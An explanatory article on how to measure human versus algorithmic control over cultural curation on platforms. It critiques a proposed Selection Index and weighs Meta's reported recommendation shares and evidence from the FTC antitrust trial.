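# Measuring AI control over cultural selection and curation on media platforms

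## What a curation decision is and how it can be attributed

A curation decision is a choice about whether to show someone an item, where to show it and how prominently, or whether to remove it. Newspaper editors, radio programmers and record-shop owners made these choices long before computers did, as did people recommending novels to friends. On large media platforms, recommender systems now do much of this work. This software gathers candidate items, scores them for a particular user, filters them and assembles what appears on the screen. Companies, courts and researchers have tried to measure how much curation these systems do. Their percentages are hard to compare because one may describe who picked an item, another what people would have seen without the software, and another who had the power to change the outcome.

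### Cultural selection

People make far more than other people will ever look at, and attention is very uneven. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) reports that fewer than one tweet in 100,000 in one large dataset reached 1,000 retweets, and that on TikTok the top fifth of an account's videos drew 76% of its views.

Researchers who study cultural evolution describe this with terms from biology. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into variation, transmission and selection. Variation is the existence of different cultural traits in a population, such as all the songs bands recorded this year. Transmission is the passing of a trait from one person to another, such as when a listener hears a song at a party and plays it to her brother. Selection is the process by which some traits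 become more common than others because more people adopt them. For example, a few of the year's songs become widely known by December, while the rest are mostly forgotten.

The term "machine culture" refers to culture that machines mediate or generate. Image generators and chatbots can add new cultural variants. In this framework, recommender systems add none, but they affect which existing variants people meet and keep. Collaborative filtering, a common technique, finds users whose histories overlap and offers each of them what the other liked. Other systems suggest whom to follow, which changes the people someone learns from. Creators respond by making what they expect the system to distribute. A band might drop a slow introduction, for example, because it expects skipped songs to rank badly. A count of what appeared on people's screens will miss this influence, which occurs before anyone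 plays the song.

Some of the demand for measurement comes from research on AI risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. If AI systems take over making and spreading culture, that dependence weakens, even if nobody planned it. The paper therefore calls for measures of human influence. For culture, it suggests tracking the share of widely consumed content created primarily by humans rather than AI, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and changes in how culture passes from one person to another.

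Nothing on that list measures who chooses what people see. This omission is odd because the same paper predicts that AI systems that create, spread and select cultural works will put selection pressure on culture. Its list for the economy includes the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Selection Index that would fill the gap by measuring the proportion of curation decisions made by humans rather than AI systems. Calculating this proportion requires a rule for attributing each decision to humans or AI, which is difficult inside a recommender system.

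### One post on its way to a screen

Suppose a street musician posts a clip, and Marta, who has never heard of the musician, sees it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes four stages between posting and viewing: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. Platforms arrange these stages differently. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in X's published code that it filters posts both before and after ranking.

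The clip first has to pass the platform's rules, which people wrote and which software or human moderators apply. Then the system gathers candidates. At YouTube, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Nearly all rejections therefore happen here, in a quick computation that does not evaluate most items in detail. Marta's choices matter at this stage because the accounts she follows supply candidates, and so do her friends' choices when they repost something. The musician's clip has neither route. It becomes a candidate because strangers with viewing histories like Marta's watched it to the end, and because engineers chose a retrieval method that selects clips this way.

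Next, a model scores each candidate. On most social platforms the score is a forecast of engagement, which combines the chances that Marta will like, share, comment on or finish the clip, with a weight for each action. The model makes the forecasts, but engineers and managers decide which actions to forecast and how to weight them. This dependence on the designers' goals is central to Edelson's *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (2025). Until 2012, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click. Clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous, and the company switched to expected watch time. The change gave a different kind of video the advantage, although the library and the audience stayed the same. Marta also influences the score without requesting anything, because the model uses her past pauses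 and skips to predict what she will do.

Filters then remove duplicates, posts Marta has already seen and posts that break age or safety rules. Platforms can also demote a post, leaving it available but harder to come across. The same essay describes a simplified simulation in which a 10% cut in the chance of seeing a post hardly changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact threshold means little outside the simulation, but the sudden drop matters because a small adjustment by a policy team can outweigh the model's score. A log of how she reached the clip would not record that adjustment.

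Finally, the system assembles the screen. It spaces out posts by the same author, inserts advertisements and leaves room for anything staff want to place by hand. Order matters a great deal because people stop scrolling. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Even in a feed with only posts from accounts the user follows, whatever sets the order largely determines which posts the user sees.

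### Attribution, counterfactual effect and control

Attributing a curation decision means identifying who or what picked the item. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes three idealised designs. In a subscription feed, the viewer picks items by following accounts. In a network feed, friends also pick items by resharing them. In an algorithmic feed, an algorithm picks items by predicted engagement, regardless of whom the viewer follows. Real platforms mix all three, so companies tend to use the access mode instead, which is the product feature through which the user reached the item.

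In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) sorted the first play of each Netflix session into four groups: recommendations, manual search, continuation of something already started, and titles saved earlier. They also credit recommendations with about 80% of the 97 billion hours that subscribers watched in the first half of 2026, but the 80% figure comes from a 2015 paper. "Recommendations" here means titles on the homepage, so someone who opens Netflix to watch a particular film and finds it in the top row would count as having followed a recommendation.

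One way to attribute a curation decision to an algorithm is to ask what people would have seen or chosen if the algorithm had been absent or different. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) did this with a statistical model of viewing choices, built from the records of two million American Netflix users. They estimate that replacing Netflix's recommender with random recommendations would lower engagement by 16%. Recommending whatever is popular would lower it by 12%, and returning to the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would lower it by 4%. The recommender's estimated effect is therefore four times as large against the first baseline as against the last. None of the three baselines is a Netflix without recommendations, since even the random version fills the homepage with titles.

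These estimates are consistent with the 80%. Most viewing starts from the homepage, but people whom the homepage serves badly mostly find something else to watch. The percentages also measure the amount of viewing, whereas cultural selection concerns which titles people watch, and every title could change while total hours stayed the same.

Spotify researchers Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) asked the counterfactual question about individual items: "would the user have streamed this content anyway?" In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, they used a holdback, an experiment in which the company withholds a recommendation from a small random group and observes whether those users still stream the item. Subtracting the streaming rate in this group from the rate among users who saw the recommendation would not give a valid effect, because the two rates cover different time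 windows. When Spotify shows a recommendation, it credits a stream that follows within minutes or hours, but when it withholds one, it waits two days for the listener to find the item independently.

The team instead trained a model to estimate both probabilities, and stopped recommending items that listeners were likely to find on their own. In a test on millions of users, this removed 7% of recommendations without significantly changing how much people listened to the recommended content. Vlontzos and colleagues infer that about 93% of the recommendations on that part of the app were reaching people who would not otherwise have discovered the content. This is a generous reading, because the 7% partly reflects a reduction target that the team used to tune its cut-offs, and the remaining 93% includes every recommendation that listeners ignored.

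Control depends on who could have changed the outcome, which access records don't show. Marta can unfollow an account, while an engineer can alter a weight that affects millions of people at once. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that most tools for controlling feeds work by removing harmful content. Bluesky is an exception, according to the paper, because it gives outside developers the access they need to build custom feeds for others to use. Someone who designs such a feed still has a good deal of control, even though an algorithm picks every post. Conversely, a company can offer a simple newest-first feed and still keep control by reserving the right to withdraw it.

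### One feed and nine percentages

In an invented example that illustrates the differences, Marta spends twenty minutes one evening on a feed of ten posts. Each time she plays or opens a post counts as one view, including replays. The newest-first feed in the table is an alternative that also has ten places, filled by the staff notice and the latest posts and reposts from accounts she follows. She can unfollow or mute any account, but this app has no setting to turn off suggestions.

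| Post | How it got into the feed | Views | Minutes | In a newest-first feed? | Could Marta have kept it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister's holiday photo | Marta follows her | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Newspaper's filmed interview | Marta follows the paper | 1 | 12 | No, too old | Yes |
| Band's tour dates | Marta follows the band | 0 | 0 | No, too old | Yes |
| Museum's opening hours | Marta follows the museum | 0 | 0 | No, too old | Yes |
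| Comedian's joke | A friend reposted it | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Local election notice | Staff placed it | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Dog on a skateboard | Recommender system | 3 | 1 | No | No |
| Football goal | Recommender system | 2 | 1 | Yes, another friend reposted it | No |
| Soup recipe | Recommender system | 1 | 2 | No | No |
| Street musician | Recommender system | 1 | 1 | No | No |

Each question gives a different share of the ten posts, and each share moves again with the unit.

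| Share of Marta's feed | Items | Views | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: the recommender system brought it in | 40% | 70% | 25% |
| Counterfactual: absent from a newest-first feed | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Control: Marta could not have kept it out | 50% | 70% | 25% |

The short clips loop, which inflates their views but adds little viewing time. The interview adds a lot of time but few views, and it accounts for most of the gap between 25% and 80% in the last column. It is attributed to Marta because she chose to follow the newspaper, but it was two days old, and she saw it only because the ranking moved it up. Without the algorithm, she would probably have watched something else, as at Netflix, so the 80% does not mean that she would have spent sixteen fewer minutes on the app.

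The rules behind the table matter as much as the choice of unit. A researcher who attributes each post to whatever set its position, rather than to whatever brought it into the feed, could reasonably write 100% in the top left cell. If the app added a switch for turning suggestions on or off, the share of posts outside Marta's control would fall from 50% to 10%, even if the posts in her feed stayed the same.

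Real figures diverge in the same way. In early 2023 Forbes reported that TikTok's staff could push chosen videos into users' main feeds, a practice known inside the company as heating. TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* relays two figures from that report. Heated videos accounted for 1 to 2% of total daily video views, while a TikTok spokesperson said promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in the main feed in the United States. The first figure is at least 500 times the second. They may cover different countries, but both could be accurate for the same feed, because a few videos shown to huge audiences can be a tiny share of videos and a noticeable share of views.

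### How outsiders can check

Companies hold the logs that would fill in Marta's table for real users. Researchers outside have to reconstruct parts of it, and Bekavac and Mayer list five standard audit methods, to which a sixth source of evidence, data donation, belongs as well:

- In a code audit, researchers read the software itself. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had done so.
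- In scraping, a program collects what a platform displays, such as search results or public posts.
- Test accounts, or sock puppets, are usually automated accounts that researchers run to observe how a platform responds to a given pattern of behaviour.
- Carrier puppets also imitate real users, but they act on the live service, for instance by placing advertisements, so their effects can reach other people.
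- In a crowdsourced audit, volunteers use the platform and report what it shows them.
- In data donation, users request their own records from a platform and give them to researchers.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) adds a legal route by imposing transparency, audit and data-access duties on online platforms. The strictest duties apply to very large online platforms, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

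## A proposed index of human control over curation

Sahoo's Selection Index would measure human control over curation in a country or other jurisdiction as a single number. It is part of a larger Cultural Human Influence Index, which Sahoo presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Both indexes respond to a concern that people might not object if AI systems took over their culture, because culture shapes what people want. If so, consumer boycotts and public consultations would be unreliable warning signs, and regulators would need a measure that works even when nobody feels a loss.

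The larger index has four parts, each running from 0 to 1.

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Production | Share of people's attention that goes to works by humans rather than AI |
| Selection | Share of curation decisions under human control |
| Participation | Share of social interaction time that people spend with other people rather than AI |
| Diversity | Variety of AI-generated culture relative to the variety of local human culture |

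The overall score is a weighted average of the four. Sahoo leaves the choice of weights to permanent citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery, with places reserved for Indigenous communities, linguistic minorities and other marginalised groups.

### How the Selection Index works

The formula for the selection part is:

π_s = Σ(r_c · H_c) / Σr_c

Here c is a channel through which content reaches people, such as a feed, a playlist or a broadcast schedule. The channel's reach is r_c, and H_c is the share of its curation decisions "made with meaningful human oversight". The result, π_s, is the average of H_c across all channels, weighted by reach.

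Oversight counts as meaningful only if a human decision-maker has the authority to override the algorithm's recommendations and the channel documents an override rate above a minimum that the citizens' assembly sets. The override rate is the fraction of the algorithm's choices that a human changes.

Operators of AI systems with a large cultural reach would report their contribution to each part of the index every quarter. If any part fell by more than a set number of percentage points within twelve months, the regulator would have to open a review, and the companies would carry the burden of proof. The assembly would also set this threshold. Sahoo doesn't suggest a figure for it or for the minimum override rate.

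### A worked example

Suppose a country has three channels: a video feed whose choices nobody oversees, a music service where editors oversee a fifth of the choices, and a broadcaster whose staff control the whole schedule.

| Channel | Reach | H | Reach × H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video feed | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Music service | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Broadcaster | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 16 |

The index is 16/100, or 0.16. The video company might point out that its staff can remove or demote any video. If that power is enough to count the feed as overseen, its H becomes 1 and the index rises to 0.76, although viewers see the same videos as before. The minimum override rate is meant to prevent this, so whether the feed meets that rate decides 60 of the 100 points in this example. A feed just below the minimum could get an H of 0 and a feed just above it an H of 1.

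Reach matters nearly as much. If the H values are the original ones but all three channels have equal reach, the index is 0.40, because the broadcaster then counts as much as a feed with six times its audience. Sahoo does not specify whether reach means people, views or hours, and that choice could change the result as much as it did for Marta's feed.

The index can also change when audiences move between platforms. If half the broadcaster's audience left for the video feed, the index would fall from 0.16 to 0.11 even if no one changed how they curate. That seems right for a measure of culture, because more of what people see would come from a channel without human oversight. It is less clear what the video company would have to justify at the review, since it would only have attracted more viewers.

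The review rule could also miss gradual change, which the index is meant to detect. With a trigger of five points, an index that fell by four points a year could go from 0.76 to 0.36 in a decade without a mandatory review. An index already below 0.05 could never trigger one. The proposal includes warning thresholds that would make assemblies revisit their own rules, and these might catch a slow decline. Comparing each year with a fixed starting year would fix the problem more directly.

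### Deciding and overseeing

In the main text, Sahoo defines the Selection Index by decisions "made by humans versus AI systems", but the formula in the appendix counts decisions that humans oversee. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, separates these roles. A human "in the loop" must act before anything happens. A human "on the loop" watches a system that runs without her and can step in. In this taxonomy, oversight always means being on the loop.

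A radio programmer who picks every song is therefore making decisions, and a moderator who watches an automated trending page is overseeing them. It isn't obvious which should count as more human control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that someone who approves every output without thinking is formally part of the decision but provides no real oversight, and that an attentive supervisor outside the process may provide better oversight. But the two definitions give different scores, and a company free to choose between them would presumably report the higher one.

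Read literally, the appendix definition gives even the broadcaster an H of 0, which lowers its index to 0.06. The broadcaster's schedulers pick the programmes themselves, so they have no algorithm to override and no override rate to document. Sahoo almost certainly did not intend this result, and a rule that automatically counts wholly human decisions would fix it.

The human share also depends on whose choices count. In Marta's feed of ten posts, six arrived because a person followed an account, reposted something or placed a notice. Only one of those people worked for the platform. The human share is therefore 60% if everyone's choices count and 10% if only staff choices do. If every post that staff could have removed counts, the share is 100%.

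The formula has no term for what users choose. Sahoo describes people facing algorithmic selection as consumers who have lost influence over what spreads. That fits someone who watches whatever comes next, but it fits less well for someone who searches for a film, mutes an account or chooses whom to follow. If a whole country switched to newest-first feeds of accounts that users had picked, the index might not rise, because no staff member would be overriding anything. Treating users as the overseers would create the opposite problem. People skip recommendations constantly, so if every skip counted as an override, almost any feed would appear to be under human control.

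Engineers are also hard to place. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in draft guidance that building an automated system is not in itself meaningful human involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* explains that design happens before any real decision, so it cannot directly influence a specific outcome. This makes sense for a job applicant who wants a person to look at her case, but in culture it leaves out some of the most powerful human choices, such as YouTube's switch from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time. If design did count, however, every feed would score 1, because people designed them all.

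### What counts as one decision

The proposal also leaves "decision" undefined. For example, a music service's editors might put 50 songs in a playlist that a million people play through, while an algorithm makes a separate 50-song mix for each of another million listeners, who also play theirs through. If each selection counts as a decision, the editors made 50 and the algorithm made 50 million, so the human share is 0.0001%. The human share is 50% if selections are weighted by how often they were played, because the editors and the algorithm each account for 50 million plays.

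Weighting by reach doesn't solve this problem, because the weights apply between channels and both products belong to one service. If the regulator treated the playlist and the mixes as two channels, the weights would produce 50% again. A company could therefore change its score by redrawing the boundaries of its channels. Rejections also complicate the count, because if each video that a feed leaves out is a decision too, human choices make up almost none of the total.

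European privacy law offers a rough definition. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, states in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (final version, September 2026) that showing a user specific content through a recommender system may in some cases be a "decision" in this sense, notably when it can have serious consequences for the person.

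This is a cautious statement about a possibility, and the examples behind it have little to do with music or video. In the earlier draft, EDPB (2025) mentioned recommendations of housing and job offers, which can have a lasting effect on someone's life. It also cited the EU's Court of Justice, which interprets "decision" broadly. The ICO's draft guidance has an example closer to media. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, it involves recommendations that nudge teenagers towards content promoting unhealthy eating.

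Meta objected to the European draft guidelines, arguing that Article 22 covers matters such as credit, employment and access to health services, and that the Board was misapplying it to ordinary recommender systems. The Board kept open the possibility that Article 22 could apply to such systems, but wrote in its consultation report (EDPB, 2026) that the final guidelines make clear that not all recommender systems pose risks.

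Even on the Board's reading, the legal definition would not give the Selection Index the unit it lacks, because it classifies recommendations by their effect on one individual. Hearing a particular pop song rarely changes anyone's life, so most cultural curation would fall outside the definition. But a slight push towards the same song, repeated for fifty million listeners, can produce a hit. Although privacy law can reasonably ignore these small decisions, an index of cultural selection has to count them.

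### Override rates as evidence of oversight

Privacy law is more useful for judging whether human oversight is real. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes 2018 European guidelines under which a company cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies an automatic result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The EU's AI Act has a similar standard for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the Act requires that a human be able to override the system, so having a person present is not enough.

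Regulators have no good way to verify an ability, a difficulty that *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* also raises. A company can name a supervisor, write the authority into her job description and make it clear that nobody expects her to use it. The best argument for including override rates in the test is that a record of overrides is at least evidence that somebody has used that authority.

But the same rate can describe very different situations. In the invented figures below, two reviewers each check 1,000 of an algorithm's choices.

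| | Good algorithm, careful reviewer | Poor algorithm, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad choices | 10 | 200 |
| Bad choices the reviewer changes | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Bad choices that reach the audience | 0 | 190 |

If the assembly sets the minimum at 3%, both channels fail. The inattentive reviewer could pass by catching twenty more bad choices, which would improve the service. The careful reviewer has already caught every bad one and could pass only by changing twenty good ones. A minimum rate therefore rewards needless overrides where the algorithm works well, and this incentive grows as the algorithm improves.

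The table also assumes that everyone agrees on what a bad choice is. Moderators can check a post against a written rule, but an editor who replaces one song with another may just have different taste. Her overrides show that she has influence, which is arguably what the index should measure, but not that listeners are better off.

Regulators and researchers tend to combine override rates with other evidence. In a 2019 post summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. This approach would accept a reviewer who agrees 99% of the time but can explain each judgement, even though she could fall below Sahoo's minimum. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends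 reviewing individual cases and checking the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend and their training alongside the correction rate. It warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily desirable.

A more direct test would be to plant items that plainly break the channel's own editorial policy and count how many the reviewer catches. The careful reviewer in the table would catch nearly all of them, and the inattentive one about one in twenty. Neither could raise their score by changing good choices.

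Scale is a separate obstacle, whichever test regulators use. Meta says that large platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year and that humans can review only a small fraction of them. Meta has an interest in saying so, but recommendations would be, if anything, harder to review. If a feed made a billion recommendations a day and each took ten seconds to check, the company would need roughly 350,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Even a conscientious company's H would stay close to 0.

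Staff can work faster by acting on many recommendations at once. Removing one video from every feed might take a single click and change ten million recommendations. A company could record this as one override or ten million, so the override rate depends on the same undefined unit as the rest of the index.

### The case for the index

Most of these problems are visible only because Sahoo wrote down a formula. Anyone who tried to calculate H for a real service would have to specify which humans and which choices they meant, and other people could then dispute the answer. General claims that algorithms control culture, or that humans remain in charge, can leave those details out. The requirement for documented overrides also makes it harder for companies to claim oversight by pointing to an organisation chart.

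Weighting by reach is also sensible. If a country had a hundred carefully edited magazines and one enormous automated feed, a simple count of channels could suggest that humans controlled most curation, even if people spent nearly all their time on the feed. Because each of the four parts can trigger a review on its own, a fall in human selection could still prompt one even if AI-generated work became more diverse.

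The strongest argument for the index is that it could show change over time. Its level may depend on disputable rules, but changes in it are still informative if the rules stay fixed. If a music service's H fell from 0.2 to 0.1 in a year under the same definition, editors would have lost some control over that service. This would work only if regulators published each channel's reach and H along with the total, because an index of 0.16 could mean that people oversee about a sixth of the decisions everywhere, or that they oversee everything on a few small channels and nothing elsewhere. These two situations would probably call for different policies.

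There is no trend to examine yet. Sahoo proposes a global dashboard but reports no values for any country and leaves empirical testing to future work. Other attempts to measure human influence over AI don't provide these values either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in people's real conversations with chatbots, which is closer to the participation part of the index than to selection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1 for effective human agency, but only as conceptual shorthand, and does not specify how influence is distributed among people. There appear to be no published index or dashboard values for human control over curation. The nearest substitutes are the shares that companies and courts have released for individual platforms.

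## Facebook, Instagram and other platforms: shares reported by companies and in court

An algorithmic share is the fraction of items, views or viewing time that someone attributes to selection by an algorithm. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported algorithmic shares to its investors in 2023 and 2024. An antitrust trial later revealed internal figures from January 2025. These figures cover the same apps but measure different things, so they do not extend the earlier series.

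### Meta's figures for investors

In April 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that AI recommendations made up more than 20% of what people saw in their Facebook and Instagram feeds, and about 40% of what they saw across Instagram as a whole. These recommendations were posts from people, groups or accounts that the user did not follow, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *People spent 24% more time on Instagram after launch of AI-powered Reels*. Instagram probably had two figures because people also use it outside the main feed, mainly to watch short videos called Reels.

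A year later, the recommended share on both apps had risen by about ten percentage points. Zuckerberg said on Meta's *First Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) that recommendations made up about 30% of posts in the Facebook feed and, for the first time, more than half of what people saw on Instagram. He also said the Facebook share had doubled over a couple of years, which implies roughly 15% in 2022.

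Recommendations still feature heavily in Meta's earnings calls, but the executives' prepared remarks in October 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 report gains in use instead of updating these shares. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5%. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said recent improvements had raised views of ordinary Facebook posts and videos by 7%, a figure the company repeated in a public summary, Meta's *2026* (2026). Meta may have made this change earlier, since Quartz relayed similar gains from the first quarter of 2025.

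These gains can't be used to calculate the share of posts that the system recommended, because time on Facebook could rise by 5% whether that share was a tenth or nearly all. Other recent figures are shares of the recommended content only, so they don't measure how much of the feed is recommended. In January 2026, 75% of recommendations on Instagram came from original posts. By Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), more than half of the recommended content in Instagram's feed was less than a day old.

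The July 2026 call also covered changes in who can influence the feed. Instagram users can now write instructions to the recommender system in ordinary language, on a page called "Your Algo". Software agents built on large language models test changes to the ranking, and Li said that more of the changes Meta launched in the first half of the year had come from them. Users and AI agents now do some of the work that engineers used to do. These changes need not affect the recommended share, which could have stayed at 50% throughout.

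Zuckerberg also expects AI-generated images and videos, personalised for the viewer, to become a large new source of content alongside posts from friends and creators. These wouldn't come from any account the viewer follows or could have followed. If Meta ever publishes the share again, it will have to decide how to classify them.

### Evidence from an antitrust trial

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in 2020, arguing that the company had a monopoly in "personal social networking" and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The make-up of people's feeds became evidence because an app that mostly shows strangers' videos competes with TikTok and YouTube, and Meta's share of a market that includes those two is too small for a monopoly. The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

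The opinion uses two terms from Meta. Connected content comes from accounts the user has friended or followed, and unconnected content comes from all other accounts. Friends' posts are only part of connected content, which also includes posts from any newspapers, footballers and shops the user follows.

The table sets the trial figures beside Zuckerberg's from 2024.

| Figure | What it measures | Where |
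|---|---|---|
| About 30% | Posts that AI recommended, April 2024 | Facebook feed |
| More than 50% | Content that AI recommended, April 2024 | All of Instagram |
| 17% | Americans' time on friends' content, January 2025 | All of Facebook |
| 7% | Americans' time on friends' content, January 2025 | All of Instagram |
| Under 15%, or 25% | Friends' posts as a share of all posts, 2025 | Facebook feed |
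| 5% | Friends' posts as a share of all posts, January 2025 | Instagram feed |
| More than 70% | Time in the For You feed, 2025 | All of TikTok |

The Facebook feed has two figures because the evidence conflicted. Testimony put friends' original posts below 15%, while an internal breakdown gave 25%. The District Court suggests that the breakdown may have included posts that friends had reshared. If so, the comedian's joke that Marta's friend reposted in her feed would count towards the 25% but not the 15%.

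Over the two years to January 2025, the share of time that Americans spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. These declines imply that the share was around 22% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram at the start of 2023. Over the same two years, the share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

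The two sets of numbers don't form a single trend from 30% recommended in 2024 to 83% in 2025. The first figure is a share of posts, while the second is a share of minutes and includes everything that isn't from a friend, whether or not it was recommended. If a Facebook feed of 100 posts had 30 recommendations, as in April 2024, and 25 posts or reshares from friends, as in January 2025, the remaining 45 would have to come from somewhere else, such as pages and groups that the user had joined. The dates don't match and the real remainder may be smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

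The court writes that feeds once full of friends' posts now mostly display unconnected content, and it supports this with the 15%, 25% and 5% figures. These figures show that most posts are not from friends, but not that most are unconnected, because posts from followed accounts are connected too. Unconnected posts may well have passed half of the Facebook feed by 2025, especially in the United States, but that would be a steep rise from the 30% that Zuckerberg gave nine months earlier.

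Reels are similarly hard to classify. The opinion treats all Reels as unconnected content, which fits how most people come across them. But users can follow someone who posts Reels, and Fox 35 Orlando's report describes recommendations to other people as an additional way that a public account's videos spread. A Reel from a comedian the user follows could reasonably go in either category.

Advertisements also complicate the total. Meta's software chooses each user's ads through an auction that favours those the user is likely to find interesting, and it adjusts how many ads each user sees. A measure of AI selection would probably include ads, while a comparison of posts from friends with posts from strangers would leave them out, which would raise every other percentage. It is unclear from Zuckerberg's remarks or the court's summary of the exhibits whether Meta counted ads.

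TikTok's figure differs from the others because it measures the share of time spent in one part of the app, regardless of what put each video there. People spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok in the For You feed, which an algorithm assembles by predicting what each user will want to watch next. The feed can also contain videos that staff have promoted, as the practice of heating showed, and videos from creators the user follows. The nearest equivalent for Facebook would be all the time spent in the main feed and on Reels. That number would include time spent on friends' posts in the feed and would be much higher than 30%.

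### Facebook's share at 30%, 83% or 100%

At least three figures for Facebook's algorithmic share are defensible. Zuckerberg's 30% is the best one for measuring attribution, although it is more than two years old. It counts the posts that were in the feed only because the recommender system found them, and leaves out posts from accounts the user had chosen.

The 83% is what remains after subtracting the 17% of time that Americans spend on friends' content. According to the court, short videos from strangers account for most of what has replaced friends' posts, so recommendations probably make up much of the 83%. But that share also includes time spent on followed pages and, presumably, on Marketplace, Facebook's classified ads section. The 83% is therefore an upper limit on AI selection, and only if we assume that the algorithm plays no part in choosing which friends' posts people see.

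The case for a figure of 100% is that Facebook ranks friends' posts along with everything else in the main feed. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that "three giant transformers", a type of neural network, run the recommendations for Facebook, Instagram and advertising. In an experiment in the trial record, described below, Meta raised and lowered the amount of friends' content in people's feeds. Even the 100% applies only to the feed, because someone who goes straight to a cousin's profile avoids the ranking.

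An index of human control such as Sahoo's would count most of the Facebook feed as human-controlled if it used the 30% figure, and none of it if it used the 100% figure. The choice between them would affect the index more than several years of real change.

### Whether users wanted the change

The share of recommended posts can grow because an algorithm pushes friends' posts aside or because friends post less. The District Court found that the second explanation was largely correct. People had moved their conversations into private messages and group chats, and many people's Facebook friend lists were a decade out of date. Faster mobile networks made video easy to watch, AI became good at finding videos, and TikTok showed how popular a feed of strangers' videos could be. According to an internal Instagram presentation, the ranking algorithm was unlikely to have caused the decline in friends'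 content, and the company was "running out of [friends and family] inventory".

If so, a newest-first feed of friends' posts would be short, and switching off the recommendations would not bring back the Facebook of 2012. But the causes are hard to separate, because the court also found that the drop in public posting was partly a result of the other changes and partly reinforced them. People have less reason to post holiday photos if the photos have to compete with professional entertainers, so the algorithm may have contributed to the shortage of friends' posts that it then filled with recommendations.

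Two sets of experiments persuaded the court that users preferred the new mix. In one, Facebook increased friends' content by 20% for some users and cut it by 20% for others, and the time they spent on the app hardly changed. In the other, Meta withheld Reels from a control group on Instagram. Users who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. A similar test on Facebook had similar results.

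The first experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it tested only a small change. If friends' posts make up 15 of every 100, a 20% change means adding or removing three. Users did not react, which suggests that they had no strong preference for slightly more or slightly fewer of these posts. The result doesn't show how they would feel about a feed with four times as many, which Meta might struggle to build because friends post so little.

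Reels had a much larger effect, but time is an imperfect measure of what people want. Total time rose by 48% and visits by a little over 10%, so the average visit must have become about a third longer. People may stay longer because they are enjoying themselves or because they find it hard to stop. The small drop in the number of people who quit is better evidence that users valued the videos, because quitting is a more deliberate choice than watching one more clip.

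The same experiment gives a rough counterfactual share. If Reels raise time on Instagram from 100 minutes to 148, about 32% of the new total would not have happened without them. Zuckerberg said in April 2024 that Reels accounted for half of all time on the app. The figures may come from different dates, but the gap suggests that without Reels, people would spend some of that time on other parts of Instagram.

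The FTC pointed to surveys in which users asked for more content from friends, and argued that Meta could ignore these requests because users had nowhere else to go. The court replied that users' behaviour contradicted their survey answers. It also saw no motive for Meta to force Reels on users, because Meta shows fewer ads with Reels and was losing revenue in the short term by shifting to them. Meta made the shift anyway because of competition from TikTok.

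In *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025), the FTC also argued that people still depended on Facebook and Instagram to keep up with friends, even as videos took up a larger share of use. It compared Meta to the only supermarket in a town, which starts selling pet food. Pet food may fill more and more of shoppers' baskets, but they still can't buy the ingredients for a lasagne at the pet shop. Americans continued to look at over a billion posts from friends and family on Meta's apps each day. That is roughly four for each of Facebook's 240 million active users in the country, so friends' posts could be a small share of a very long feed.

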